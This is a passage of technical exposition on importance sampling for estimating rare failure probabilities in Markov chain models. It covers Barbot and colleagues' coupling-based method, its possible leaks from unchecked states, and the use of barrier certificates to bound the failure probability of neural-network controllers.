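In a variant where failure means only that the second queue, which holds 25 customers, overflows, v(s₀) was 1.16 × 10⁻⁵ and 5,000 runs gave an estimate of 1.48 × 10⁻⁶. The exact 95% bound from such a sample is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, whereas 5,000 crude Monte Carlo runs with no failures would give a bound of 6.0 × 10⁻⁴. The method also works on models too large for other approaches. In a model of 11 interacting random walkers, ignoring their interactions reduced the number of states from about 8 trillion to 4.5 million,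 and the estimated failure probability was 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁸.

It is hard to find a simpler model whose failure probability isn't much higher than the real system's. In another queueing problem, the simpler model's failure probability was far above the true one even when the model was nearly as large as the original, which Barbot and colleagues call unsatisfactory. A companion paper, *Importance Sampling for Model Checking of Continuous Time Markov Chains*, extends the method to continuous time and to properties with deadlines.

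Barbot and colleagues proved the coupling by hand, so a mistake is possible. The program calculates the average of v at each step, so it would detect a violation if a run visited a state where that average increases. Violations in unvisited states would go undetected. If the real system reaches states with undetected violations with probability η, then η is the leak, and it adds to the bound as before. Barbot and colleagues also describe a version for models that don't satisfy the condition. It rescales the proposal where necessary, but the weights of failing runs then have no upper limit.

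For a neural controller, a barrier certificate could replace the simpler model. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) trains neural networks as such certificates and uses them to prove that a controller is safe either almost surely or with at least a given probability. In its usual probabilistic form, a barrier certificate is a non-negative function B of the state that is at least 1 at every failure and never increases on average from one step to the next. This alone proves that μ is at most B(s₀).

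Replacing v with B in the proposal gives every failing run a weight of at most B(s₀). After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound is then about 3B(s₀)/n, compared with B(s₀) from the certificate alone. With a certificate that proves a failure probability below 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, 10,000 clean runs could support a claim of 10⁻⁹. The tester would have to calculate the average of B over the next state at every step. The certificate's conditions would also need a sound proof, because training a network to satisfy them on sampled states leaves the same kind of leak as any other learned set.
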